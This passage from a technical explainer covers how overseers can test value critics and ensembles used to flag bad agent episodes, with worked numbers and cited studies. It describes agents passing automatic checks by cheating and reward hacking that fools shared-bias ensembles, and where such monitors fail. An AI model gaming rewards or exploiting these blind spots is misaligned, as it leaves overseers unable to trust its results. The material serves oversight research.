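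False alarms are another problem. Suppose 1% of states are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of ordinary states. Only about 16% of its alarms will be correct. An episode with 600 ordinary states would produce about 30 false alarms, so reviewers would need a rule for combining alarms, such as flagging an episode only when many states in a row look unusual.

None of these tests involves a case like the moved coin or the ring of Go stones, where only the arrangement of familiar objects is new. Almost every Go position after the opening is new, so a useful detector would have to identify which differences matter. An agent may also handle a new background well, so novelty alone doesn't imply danger.

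Even so, a novelty score can help an overseer decide when to trust a critic. If the policy and critic have separate networks, the overseer should measure novelty in the critic's features too, since the policy's features may lack information that the critic uses. Disagreement within an ensemble of critics may also indicate unfamiliar states. In the example of 1,000 episodes a day, reviewers could reserve some of their 150 reviews for episodes with high values and high novelty, which a ranking by lowest value would put near the bottom.

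## Can Bellman errors or an ensemble reveal that a critic is wrong?

Bellman errors and ensembles can expose some of a critic's mistakes, but neither can show that a critic is right. Bellman errors measure whether a critic's estimates agree with one another, and an ensemble measures whether several critics agree, so estimates that are all wrong can still pass either check. Both checks are attractive because overseers can use them without knowing the true values.

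### Consistency and accuracy

A policy's true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which states that the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. The Bellman error is the gap between the two sides when a critic's estimates replace the true values:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big]$$

The Bellman error is the average TD error with its sign reversed. An overseer can estimate it from unfinished episodes, and if it is zero for every state and action, the critic is exactly right. It therefore seems sensible to trust the critic with the smallest Bellman errors.

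Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why this can go wrong. Let $\Delta = Q - Q^\pi$ be the value error, and replace $Q$ with $Q^\pi + \Delta$ on both sides of the equation. The true values and the reward cancel, which leaves

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

The Bellman error is the value error now minus the discounted value error at the next step, so errors of the same sign largely cancel. With a discount of 0.99, a critic that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. A critic that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, even though its value errors are the same size. Without discounting, a constant error produces no Bellman error until the last step.

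If $C$ is the average absolute Bellman error over the states and actions that the policy visits, then

$$\frac{C}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta| \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount of 0.99 and an average absolute Bellman error of 1, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. It is about 0.5 if the value errors alternate between +0.5 and −0.5 from one step to the next. It is 100 if every estimate is 100 too high, because the next step's discounted error is 99 and the Bellman error is the difference, 1. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on a single 1,000-step episode of a simulated running robot, the ratio of value error to Bellman error came close to both limits.

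The signs of the Bellman errors contain the missing information. If an overseer follows the policy to the end of its episodes and adds up the discounted Bellman errors over each one, the average total is the value error. But an overseer who has complete episodes from the current policy can compare the critic with the returns directly.

### Zero error on the records

Incomplete records create a worse problem. In Fujimoto and colleagues' example, an action leads from state $s_0$ to state $s_1$, and every reward is 0, so every true value is 0. The records contain the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ but nothing after it.

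With a discount of 0.99, a critic could value $s_0$ at 99 and $s_1$ at 100. The Bellman error for the recorded step is then

$$99 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$$

The critic is perfectly consistent with the records, but its value for $s_0$ is wrong by 99. The same can happen with an error of any size $C$, if the critic values $s_0$ at $C$ and $s_1$ at $C/\gamma$. A correct estimate can also have a large Bellman error. If the critic correctly values $s_0$ at 0 but values $s_1$ at −100, the recorded step has a Bellman error of 99.

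Extrapolation errors can therefore escape this check when an overseer uses old records to judge a new policy.

### Three ways to fit a critic

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice with five simulated robots. They trained critics to evaluate a fixed expert policy in three ways:

- **Bellman residual minimisation** reduces the squared Bellman error directly, by adjusting the estimates on both sides of the equation.
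- **Fitted Q-evaluation** adjusts only the current estimate and treats the next one as a fixed target, which it updates from time to time.
- **Monte Carlo regression** fits the observed returns and doesn't use the Bellman equation.

With a million steps of the expert's own experience, Bellman residual minimisation generally had the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo regression, but it typically had the highest value error.

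The researchers then collected data with noisier versions of the expert. At a noise level of 0.1, for example, the robot took a random action 10% of the time and slightly altered its other actions. The table shows the mean squared Bellman error and the average value error, as a share of the average true value, for two of the robots.

| Robot | Noise in the data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
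|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | None | 0.96 | 3% | 38.96 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 2.02 | 36% | 1,375.71 | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144.04 | 25% |
| Humanoid | None | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

In the last row, an overseer who chose the critic with the lower Bellman error would have chosen the one with six times the value error. Residual minimisation can reduce the Bellman error by changing the later state's estimate, even if neither state's estimate becomes more accurate. Fitted Q-evaluation can't do this, because its target stays fixed during each update.

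Bellman errors are still useful for some comparisons. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, among critics trained by the same method, Bellman error correlated strongly with value error on the policy's own data. This is probably because such critics are biased in similar ways. An overseer could therefore treat a rise in one critic's Bellman error on fresh episodes as a warning, but shouldn't use Bellman errors to choose between critics trained in different ways.

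### Chance makes the check harder

The robots' simulators and the expert policy were deterministic, so each TD error equaled the Bellman error. When what happens next is partly random, a large TD error may be due to chance. Averaging squared TD errors doesn't remove the effect of this randomness, and can make a wrong critic look better than a perfect one.

A wrong critic can have smaller TD errors than the true value function. In a five-step task where a fair coin toss at the first step decides whether the agent will succeed, the true value jumps from 0.5 to either 1 or 0 and then stays there, so its squared TD errors total 0.25. A critic that moves from 0.5 to the same outcome in five steps of 0.1 has squared TD errors that total only 0.05, although its estimates are wrong for most of the episode.

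An overseer needs the average next value for each state and action to measure the Bellman error, but ordinary records usually contain only one outcome for each pair. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) estimates this average by regression, using a set of candidate simulators to limit the possible answers. This method works best if one of the simulators is correct.

An overseer could also train a second model to predict the critic's errors. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) shows that this model estimates the value error if it is fitted to observed returns, but the Bellman error if it is trained by TD. In the TD case, the overseer must add up the model's predictions over later states to estimate the value error. With a discount of 0.99, the paper's bound allows mistakes in those predictions to grow a hundredfold, or more if the data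 covers later states poorly.

### Building an ensemble

An ensemble checks whether several critics agree, rather than whether one critic is self-consistent. Critics that started out different should end up with similar estimates of a state's value if the data determines that value, but their estimates should remain far apart where there is little data. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) describes ensembles of independently trained critics as a reliable standard for estimating uncertainty about values.

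Developers make the members differ in three main ways, which they can combine:

1. They start each network from different random weights.
2. They give each network a different random sample of the data, which is called bootstrapping in statistics but is unrelated to bootstrapped value targets.
3. They add a different fixed random function, called a randomised prior, to each network's output.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) combines all three. With a randomised prior, member $k$ estimates

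$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)$$

where training changes $f_k$ but not $p_k$. If the prior adds 0.3 in a familiar state, $f_k$ learns to subtract 0.3. In an unfamiliar state, nothing teaches $f_k$ to cancel the prior, so the members should continue to disagree.

The usual disagreement score is the standard deviation of the $M$ estimates around their mean $\bar Q$:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big(Q_k(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2}$$

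*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead adds up the distances from the mean. It also points out that outsiders can train value functions from a record of the agent's states, actions and rewards, even if the agent has no critic. *UNIQ* (2026) warns that the scale of disagreement depends on the task. A spread of 0.05 could be ordinary in one task and alarming in another, so reviewers should compare each episode with similar ones.

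Disagreement among ensemble members doesn't measure how much the outcome depends on chance. If success depends on a fair coin toss, the members of a good ensemble will all predict 0.5. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by training each member to predict a range of possible returns. The members' disagreement about that range measures the uncertainty that more data could resolve, while the width of their average range measures the uncertainty due to chance.

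### Five critics with the same mistake

Suppose five critics give an episode values of 0.79, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.85, but its true value is 0.40. The mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.02. The close agreement suggests that the estimate is reliable, but the mean is wrong by 0.42, which is 21 times the standard deviation.

The critics' average squared error has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_k (V_k - V)^2 = (\bar V - V)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_k (V_k - \bar V)^2$$

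Here the shared error is 0.1764 and the disagreement is 0.0004, or about 0.2% of their sum. Subtracting twice the spread from the ensemble's mean, as a precaution, wouldn't help much, since the result is still 0.78.

An ensemble's estimates can also disagree widely when their mean is correct. If the five estimates were 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, the standard deviation would be 0.21, but the mean of 0.40 would be exactly right.

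Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If the true value of an episode were 0.42 higher and every critic's error 0.42 lower, the critics would produce the same five scores.

Adding more critics doesn't solve this. If $J$ critics have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

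$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent critics. With a correlation of 0.5, five critics are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

Measures based on the lowest estimate have the same limitation. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) note in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* that noise shared by identical critics does not change the gap between their mean and their minimum. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) allow for shared error in *CARE-VI* by adding a minimum level of uncertainty, which they set in advance and check on separate data. In their controlled test this minimum was 0.05, which would be far too small for an error of 0.42.

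### Shared training targets

Critics that start from different weights can still become too similar if they learn from the same bootstrapped targets. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies ensembles that learn from a fixed dataset and use disagreement between critics to lower the values of uncertain actions. Many such methods give all the critics one cautious target, such as the mean of their estimates for the next state minus the standard deviation.

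Suppose two critics value the next state at 0.2 and 0.8, with no reward and no discounting. If each learns from its own estimate, their targets for the earlier state are 0.2 and 0.8, so the disagreement carries back to that state. If they share a target equal to the mean of their estimates minus the standard deviation, both learn towards 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Their estimates for the earlier state are then low, but the critics may agree on them, so an overseer would see no sign of the disagreement that lowered them.

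Ghasemipour and colleagues also show that shared targets can turn the intended penalty for uncertainty into a bonus. Their proof treats the critics as infinitely wide neural networks. Let $X$ be the differences that remain among the critics' estimates before errors from later states carry back, and let the matrix $B$ describe how training carries them back. The penalties are

$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(BX)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[X^2\big]}$$

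The penalty with independent targets can never be negative, but the penalty with shared targets can, because $B$ can contain negative numbers. Suppose the row of $B$ for one state is (1, −0.5) and the corresponding differences are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4. The penalty is 0.22 with independent targets. With shared targets, it is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the method raises the value of an uncertain action.

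In 1,000 small simulations with linear models, the researchers found 221 stable cases in which the penalty became a bonus for at least one action. They then tested a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to cross a maze from recordings of other journeys. With shared targets, the robot failed completely in the harder mazes, whether the ensemble had 4 critics or 64. The code for independent targets differed by only two lines, but with them the robot's average score rose from 46.8 with 4 critics to 72.6 with 64 in one of the two largest mazes, and from 58.2 to 71.4 in the other.

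These scores measure the policies, so they are indirect evidence about the uncertainty estimates. On simpler robot tasks, increasing the number of critics from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference.

Fully separate networks are slow to train. With 64 of them, training ran at 11% of the speed of a single critic, compared with 88% when the networks shared all but the last layer. But the faster ensembles were unreliable in the mazes. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a similar problem in models that predict a robot's movements. At 100 steps ahead, the uncertainty estimates from separate networks were about twice as good as those from networks with shared layers, but they were still overconfident by a factor of 5.2. Ranges that should have contained the truth 68% of the time did so only 15% of the time.

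Separate networks can also become more alike during training. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020) tracked two Q-networks in a simple game and found that their internal features repeatedly became very similar. The agent earned lower returns at those times, though one training run can't show which caused the other.

### Reward models make the same errors

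Ensembled reward models for language models often have even more in common than critics do, because developers fine-tune them from the same base model on the same human preferences. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Some exploits worked on every member because they all made similar errors. Ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed.

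*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that as such an ensemble grows, independent errors average out and the policy approaches the one that optimizing the members' shared, biased reward would produce. Adding members therefore makes the ensemble more stable but doesn't correct the shared bias.

Disagreement within an ensemble is also a weak guide to which of a reward model's predictions are wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used an ensemble to choose which pairs of summaries people should compare next, and found no significant improvement. On artificial data, where the researchers knew how much of the uncertainty was due to chance, disagreement correlated only weakly with error even in the best case, although larger ensembles did better.

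The same problem affects models that simulate people's answers to questions. *Wrong Together* (2026) found that the simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors. If the rest were independent, even a very large ensemble would be worth only about 1.7 independent simulators. Disagreement among the simulators identified wrong estimates with an AUC of 0.71 for absolute levels and 0.87 for contrasts between estimates. Shared errors partly cancel in a contrast, so critics' disagreement about which of two actions is better may be more informative than their disagreement about either action's value, though this would need testing.

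### Does disagreement predict value error?

*BCPPO* (2026) provides the most direct test. It trained ensembles of five critics to predict the future costs of simulated robots' actions. The researchers ran 15 trained policies for 300 episodes and compared the critics' disagreement at each of 223,607 steps with the error in their mean prediction.

The average rank correlation was −0.030, and the AUC for identifying the largest 10% of errors was 0.520. Both are consistent with chance. If 60 of 1,000 episodes had badly wrong estimates and disagreement ranked them with an AUC of 0.52, about 10 of them would be among the 150 episodes with the most disagreement. A random selection of 150 would include 9 on average.

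Disagreement did identify rare, costly events, with an average AUC of 0.868, though only 7 of the 15 policies had episodes that allowed this test. It also rose slightly when the researchers altered the robots' actions.

The researchers then removed the 20% of training steps with the largest observations to see whether the critics would disagree about that region. The AUC for recognising such steps in new episodes from the critics' disagreement was 0.753, compared with 0.585 for critics trained on an equally large random sample. But the correlation between disagreement and value error rose by only 0.003. When they trained the critics on observed costs instead of bootstrapped targets, the correlation rose by 0.128.

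This suggests that part of the problem was bias in the bootstrapped targets, which all five critics shared. Observed costs are also the same for every critic, but they don't contain another critic's mistakes. However, training on observed costs produced no clear gain when the researchers chose the missing region differently.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found another way bootstrapping can make disagreement between critics a less useful sign of error. They evaluated fixed policies for two simulated robots and estimated the true values by averaging 16 runs from each test state. With randomised priors and ordinary TD training, the critics disagreed about equally in familiar and unfamiliar states.

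The cause is that subtracting the prior from both sides of the training equation changes the reward that the trainable network sees to

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,p_k(s',a') - p_k(s,a)$$

This has the same form as potential-based shaping, but with a random potential. The network has to learn this noise along with the real reward, and bootstrapping spreads its mistakes. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained separate networks to predict the reward, cancel the prior and carry uncertainty back from later states. In a pole-balancing task, disagreement then became a better indicator of both unfamiliar states and value error. In a running task, it improved on both only when the priors were smooth enough. Even with the new method, the value estimates were poor in some rarely visited states.

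The same researchers compared several kinds of ensemble on eight prediction tasks outside reinforcement learning. The AUC measures how well disagreement within an ensemble separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones with large errors.

| Ensemble | AUC for unfamiliar inputs | Correlation with size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random networks as priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
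| Priors that vary over short distances | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The ensemble that was best at recognising unfamiliar inputs was the worst at ranking the critic's errors by size. An overseer therefore needs to test an ensemble for its intended use, because recognising unfamiliar inputs well doesn't show that it can find the critic's largest errors.

### When the world changes

In ensembles of world models, which predict what will happen next rather than future reward, disagreement can fail to signal error after the environment changes. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three models to predict a task in which a simulated robot pushes a block. In ordinary conditions, the models' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with their one-step prediction error.

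When the researchers made the floor slippery, prediction error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block, raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

The models had learned to use the robot's own velocity and ignore how the block responded to being pushed. None of them represented the information that would have revealed the change, so the change would not make them disagree. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more varied ensemble to solve the problem. The models would need to use information about how objects respond.

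Disagreement also becomes a weaker sign of error as a model predicts further ahead. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that some world models drift towards familiar situations when they predict from their own earlier predictions. Disagreement then shrinks while the predictions become less accurate, which may make expected rewards too optimistic. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 when the actions came from the task policy, but 0.027 when they were random.

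These figures are for world models, so they don't show how often value ensembles fail. But an ensemble of critics trained before the floor became slippery could fail for the same reason if every member had learned to ignore the block's response.

### What disagreement can catch

Strong disagreement between critics is evidence of a mistake. If one critic estimates 0.3 and another 0.9 for the same policy, at least one of them is wrong by 0.3 or more. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) makes the same point about statistical models, and adds that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy because all the members may have reached the same wrong answer. The amount of disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the largest error in the ensemble, but not a maximum.

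Ensembles are best at catching errors caused by too little data or by chance problems in training. If only three of an agent's past episodes involved a certain tool, critics trained with different starting weights and data samples may value its use very differently. They may also disagree if one network has trained badly.

Ensembles usually can't catch errors that come from something all the members share:

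- Bootstrapped targets that are too high will raise every critic's estimates.
- If the agent has changed since the critics last trained, they may agree about the old policy.
- If the inputs leave out an important fact, no critic can take it into account.
- If the agent has found a way to cheat the reward, accurate critics will agree that cheating pays.

In the example of 1,000 episodes a day, ranking by disagreement might therefore not move up the 20 bad episodes that pass the automatic check by cheating.

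Reviewers should also check that disagreement adds information beyond the average estimate. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) simulated ensembles of classifiers with a fixed number of reviews. Reviewing the cases with the most disagreement caught fewer errors than reviewing those where the average prediction was least certain. *Wrong Together* found the reverse for contrasts. Disagreement had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for a measure of uncertainty in the combined answers. Which works better seems to depend on how much of the error the ensemble members share.

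Overseers can make an ensemble more informative by varying more than the random seed. They could train some critics on observed returns and others with bootstrapping, so that a bias from bootstrapping would appear as disagreement between the two groups. They could also use different network designs or separately pretrained models. Exposing a mistake that all the groups still share takes outside evidence, such as held-out returns. But a single return is partly luck, and Afrin and Shihab's analysis implies that bad luck in one return would look like an error shared by every critic.

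## How can a critic be checked against held-out returns?

Overseers can check a critic by running the agent on new episodes and comparing the critic's predictions with the returns that follow. This can expose mistakes that Bellman errors and ensembles miss, but not a flaw in the reward itself. A few hundred episodes are also too few to measure rare failures.

### Running the test

The test has six steps:

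1. Freeze the policy and the critic, along with anything else that affects the agent's behaviour, such as its prompt, its tools and the randomness in its choices.
2. Decide in advance how to turn the critic's estimates into a score and how many episodes to flag. Choosing these after seeing the results would make the critic look better than it is.
3. Run the agent on fresh tasks, in the same proportions as in ordinary use, and save the critic's estimates.
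4. Calculate the return that followed each estimate, using the same reward and discount as in the critic's training.
5. Sort the estimates into bins and plot the average return in each bin against the average estimate. This plot is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated critic's points lie on its diagonal.
6. For each type of task, report the precision among the flagged episodes and the rank correlation between estimates and returns. If episodes can only pass or fail, AUC is easier to interpret than rank correlation.

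The table shows a made-up result for 1,000 episodes, of which 60 fail. The critic gives one estimate per episode, halfway through.

| Critic's estimate | Episodes | Average estimate | Share that passed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 50 | 0.55 | 70.0% | 15 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 150 | 0.83 | 88.0% | 18 |
| Above 0.90 | 800 | 0.97 | 96.6% | 27 |

The expected calibration error is only 0.018, because most episodes are in the top bin, where the critic is almost exactly right. In the lowest bin its estimates are 15 percentage points too low. The standard error there is about 6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

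If the failures in the middle bin are evenly spread, the 150 lowest estimates include 27 of the 60 failures. That is a precision of 18%, three times that of random choice. But another 27 failures are in the top bin, which reviewers never reach.

Separate results for each type of task matter because a critic can score well just by recognising hard tasks. In the earlier example of 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, a critic could give every task the true pass rate for its type, 0.98 for easy tasks and 0.78 for hard ones. Its overall AUC would be 0.78, but within each type its AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance at telling a good attempt from a bad one.

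Overseers should also count independent episodes rather than estimates. *Start Classifying* tested its critics on 7,680 partial answers from 30 problems. If a critic's errors on the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, those 7,680 estimates give about as much information as 99 independent ones. To calculate a margin of error, overseers can repeatedly resample the problems, along with all their estimates.

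When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, there is also a quick check for average bias. Let $p$ be the success rate, and let $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$ be the critic's average estimates for successful and failed attempts. If the critic is right on average, then

$$\frac{\bar V_0}{1 - \bar V_1} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the standard critic in *Start Classifying*, the ratio on the left rose from 0.134 to 2.63 during training. An unbiased critic would produce those ratios only if the success rate rose from 12% to 72%. *Start Classifying* treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of balanced training, but for an unbiased critic the ratio is 1 only when half of the attempts succeed.

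### Estimating the value of a single state

A single return can't show whether an estimate of 0.7 was right, because the episode either passes or fails. Branching, which researchers used to test critics for language models, solves this by averaging the returns of many continuations from the same state. If the true chance of success is $p$, the standard error with $N$ independent continuations is

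$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

| Continuations | Standard error when $p = 0.5$ | Standard error when $p = 0.94$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.237 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.015 |

With 16 continuations and a true value of 0.5, even a perfect critic would appear to be wrong by about 0.125. Halving this sampling error takes four times as many continuations. Overseers can correct for it on average by subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(N-1)$ from each squared error, where $\hat p$ is the share of the $N$ continuations that succeeded.

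Drops in value are harder to test because both ends of the drop are uncertain. When the true value is near 0.5 and each point has 256 continuations, the difference between two points has a standard error of 0.044, so a drop of 0.05 would be barely distinguishable from noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take about 800 continuations from each point.

The best way to divide a fixed number of continuations among states depends on what the overseer wants to know. To estimate the critic's average bias, 4,096 states with one continuation each are better than 16 states with 256 each. The noise from the continuations is the same either way, but the larger sample of states is more representative. Branching, or running many continuations from one state, is more useful for checking particular alarms. An overseer could branch just before and just after each flagged drop, and do the same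 at some randomly chosen points to look for drops that the critic missed.

Branching requires returning to exactly the same state. For a language model answering a mathematics question, the text so far is enough. A coding agent also needs its files and running programs restored, and some actions can't be undone, such as an agent sending an email or a robot breaking a cup. Branching can also take a lot of computation. In *Start Classifying*, 256 continuations from each of 7,680 partial answers come to almost two million. Where branching is impossible, overseers can still compare groups of estimates with single returns, or edit a state and check whether the critic's values are in the right order, as Naderi and colleagues did in Crafter.

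### Choosing what to compare the critic with

A critic can predict its training targets well on new data and still predict actual returns poorly. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports this in agents trained by policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. The paper compares critics' predictions with both training targets and actual returns, on state-action pairs from the training data and on new ones.

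| Comparison | Pairs from training | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Error against the training target | Small | Small |
| Error against actual returns | Small | About 50% |

Only the comparison with held-out returns exposed the problem. The training targets partly consisted of the critic's own estimates, and the critic's errors against returns in the training data were probably small partly because it had fit chance outcomes in those episodes.

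The 50% figure may overstate the critics' error, because individual returns vary by chance and even the true value function wouldn't match them exactly. Averaging many continuations from each state would separate this chance variation from the critics' error. However, later work also found that critics often fit returns poorly. Marchesini and Amato (2023) report in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* that value networks get stuck in local optima, where small adjustments no longer help. To fix this, they search among slightly altered copies of the network for one that fits better.

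In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) suggest a simpler cause, that developers may update the critic too few times between policy changes. The default number of critic updates per round ranged from 5 to 80 in four reinforcement learning libraries. The researchers varied this number in five simulated robot tasks and measured the return minus the critic's estimate for the starting state. With 50 or more updates, the difference fluctuated around zero, and a basic policy-gradient method matched or outperformed PPO.

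This is good evidence that more training can remove a critic's average bias, but an average error of zero doesn't establish that the critic ranks episodes well. The test also covered only starting states, while an overseer looking for trouble needs accurate estimates later in the episode. The agent's random exploration was turned off during the test, so the tested policy differed slightly from the one the critic had learned to evaluate. The paper doesn't claim that its results extend to language models.

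### When failures are rare

A test with no failures doesn't prove that failures never happen. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose an overseer reads 300 episodes that the critic rated above 0.90 and finds nothing wrong. The upper limit on the failure rate for such episodes is then about 1%, so if the agent completes 800 of them a day, up to about 8 could still be bad. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

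The formula assumes independent episodes. If the 300 episodes are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and all ten attempts at a task end the same way, the test has only 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5%.

Measuring what share of failures a critic catches takes even more episodes. With a failure rate of 1%, a test of 300 episodes will include about three failures. If the critic flags all three, its true catch rate could be as low as 37%. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of failures, it would have to flag 59 failures out of 59, which would take about 5,900 episodes.

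Overseers can collect more failures by testing on unusually hard tasks. But the critic may detect those failures more or less reliably than ordinary ones, and its precision will be higher than in ordinary use because failures make up more of the test. If overseers sample some kinds of episode more heavily than others, they need to weight the results, as the next section explains.

### Harm that the reward doesn't measure

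Held-out returns can't show that the reward is wrong, because they are computed from the same reward the critic was trained on. In the example of 1,000 episodes a day, 20 pass the automatic check by cheating. The test counts these as successes, so a critic looks more accurate if it rates them highly.

A bonus in the reward can make an accurate prediction hard to interpret. In one experiment in *Start Classifying*, a language model could run code while it solved mathematics problems. The paper defines the reward for a correct answer as 2 if the model took more than two turns and 1 if it didn't. A value of 1 could therefore mean that a correct answer is certain within two turns, or that a longer attempt has a 50% chance of success. Held-out returns could confirm the estimate in both cases, so an overseer who cares about correctness should test the critic against correctness separately.

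For broader kinds of harm, people have to label the episodes. Reviewers should read a random sample without seeing the critic's estimates, mark the episodes they would want to act on, and then calculate AUC and precision from those labels. A random 150 of the day's 1,000 episodes would include about 3 of the 20 that involved cheating, so at that rate reviewers would need about a week to collect 20 examples. Their labels will also miss any harm that the episode's record doesn't show.

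### Testing again as the policy changes

A test applies only to the policy that overseers tested. Wang and colleagues explain why an old test can become unreliable after even a small update. In chaotic tasks, where small differences grow quickly, the expected return can change in proportion to the size of the update raised to a power $\alpha$ below 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, making an update 100 times smaller may make the change in return only 10 times smaller.

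Further training can also steer the policy towards the critic's mistakes. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, studied a similar problem in automated AI research. They trained a model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to how small language models learn. Trying every proposal would have taken too many resources, so another model, GPT-6 Sol, used records of past experiments to predict each proposal's gain. Training rewarded proposals with high predicted gains.

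The predictor forecasts the result of one experiment rather than a sum of future rewards, so it isn't a critic. But its errors affect training in a similar way, because proposals it overrates become more common.

Lin and colleagues compared a predictor that always used the same 100 records with one that also received new results during training. After steps 16, 40 and 64, they ran some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the outcomes to its records. These three rounds took 100 experiments in total, and they added a fourth round in a longer run.

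With fixed records, the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. With new records, it stayed at or above 61%. The two predictors were judging different proposals by then, so the researchers also scored identical proposals with the old and new records. At step 96, accuracy was 46% with the old records and 61% with the new ones, so the new records did improve accuracy.

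One proposal changed how much text a model called NanoChat processed before each update. The predictor had no record of this change and predicted a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, but the real reward was about −1.46. In the run with fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other run, the change was tested seven times in the first round of experiments and made the model worse in five. The predicted reward fell to −1.66, and the change's share of proposals fell to 8%.

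The choice of experiments also mattered. When the researchers ran randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the average real gain at the end was 10.84 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 17.06 for the highest-rated proposals and 14.76 when they kept 200 records fixed throughout. One random experiment happened to succeed on its own task, and the predictor then overrated the same change on other tasks, where it usually did harm.

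The equivalent for a critic is to run new tests after each major policy update, including tests of the actions or episodes that the critic now rates highest. Overseers also need a random sample, because the highest estimates tend to be overestimates. A result no longer counts as held out once developers use it to improve the critic. Lin and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on a separate set of 60 cases whose results they never gave to the predictor. They also warn that neither predicted nor measured gains guarantee that a change is safe.

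### Putting an interval around a return

Overseers can also use held-out returns to put a range around each new prediction. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used conformal prediction to limit false alarms, and a similar method works for returns:

1. Collect $n$ held-out episodes, and choose the same point in each, such as the start.
2. Calculate the absolute difference between the critic's estimate and the return in each episode.
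3. Sort the differences, and take number $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ from the smallest, rounding up. Call it $q$.
4. For a new episode, report the range from $\hat V - q$ to $\hat V + q$.

With 99 episodes and a target of 90%, $q$ is the 90th smallest difference. If $q$ is 0.3 and the critic estimates 2.0, the range is 1.7 to 2.3. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) gives the standard guarantee for a new return $G$ and its range $C$:

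$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(G \in C) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

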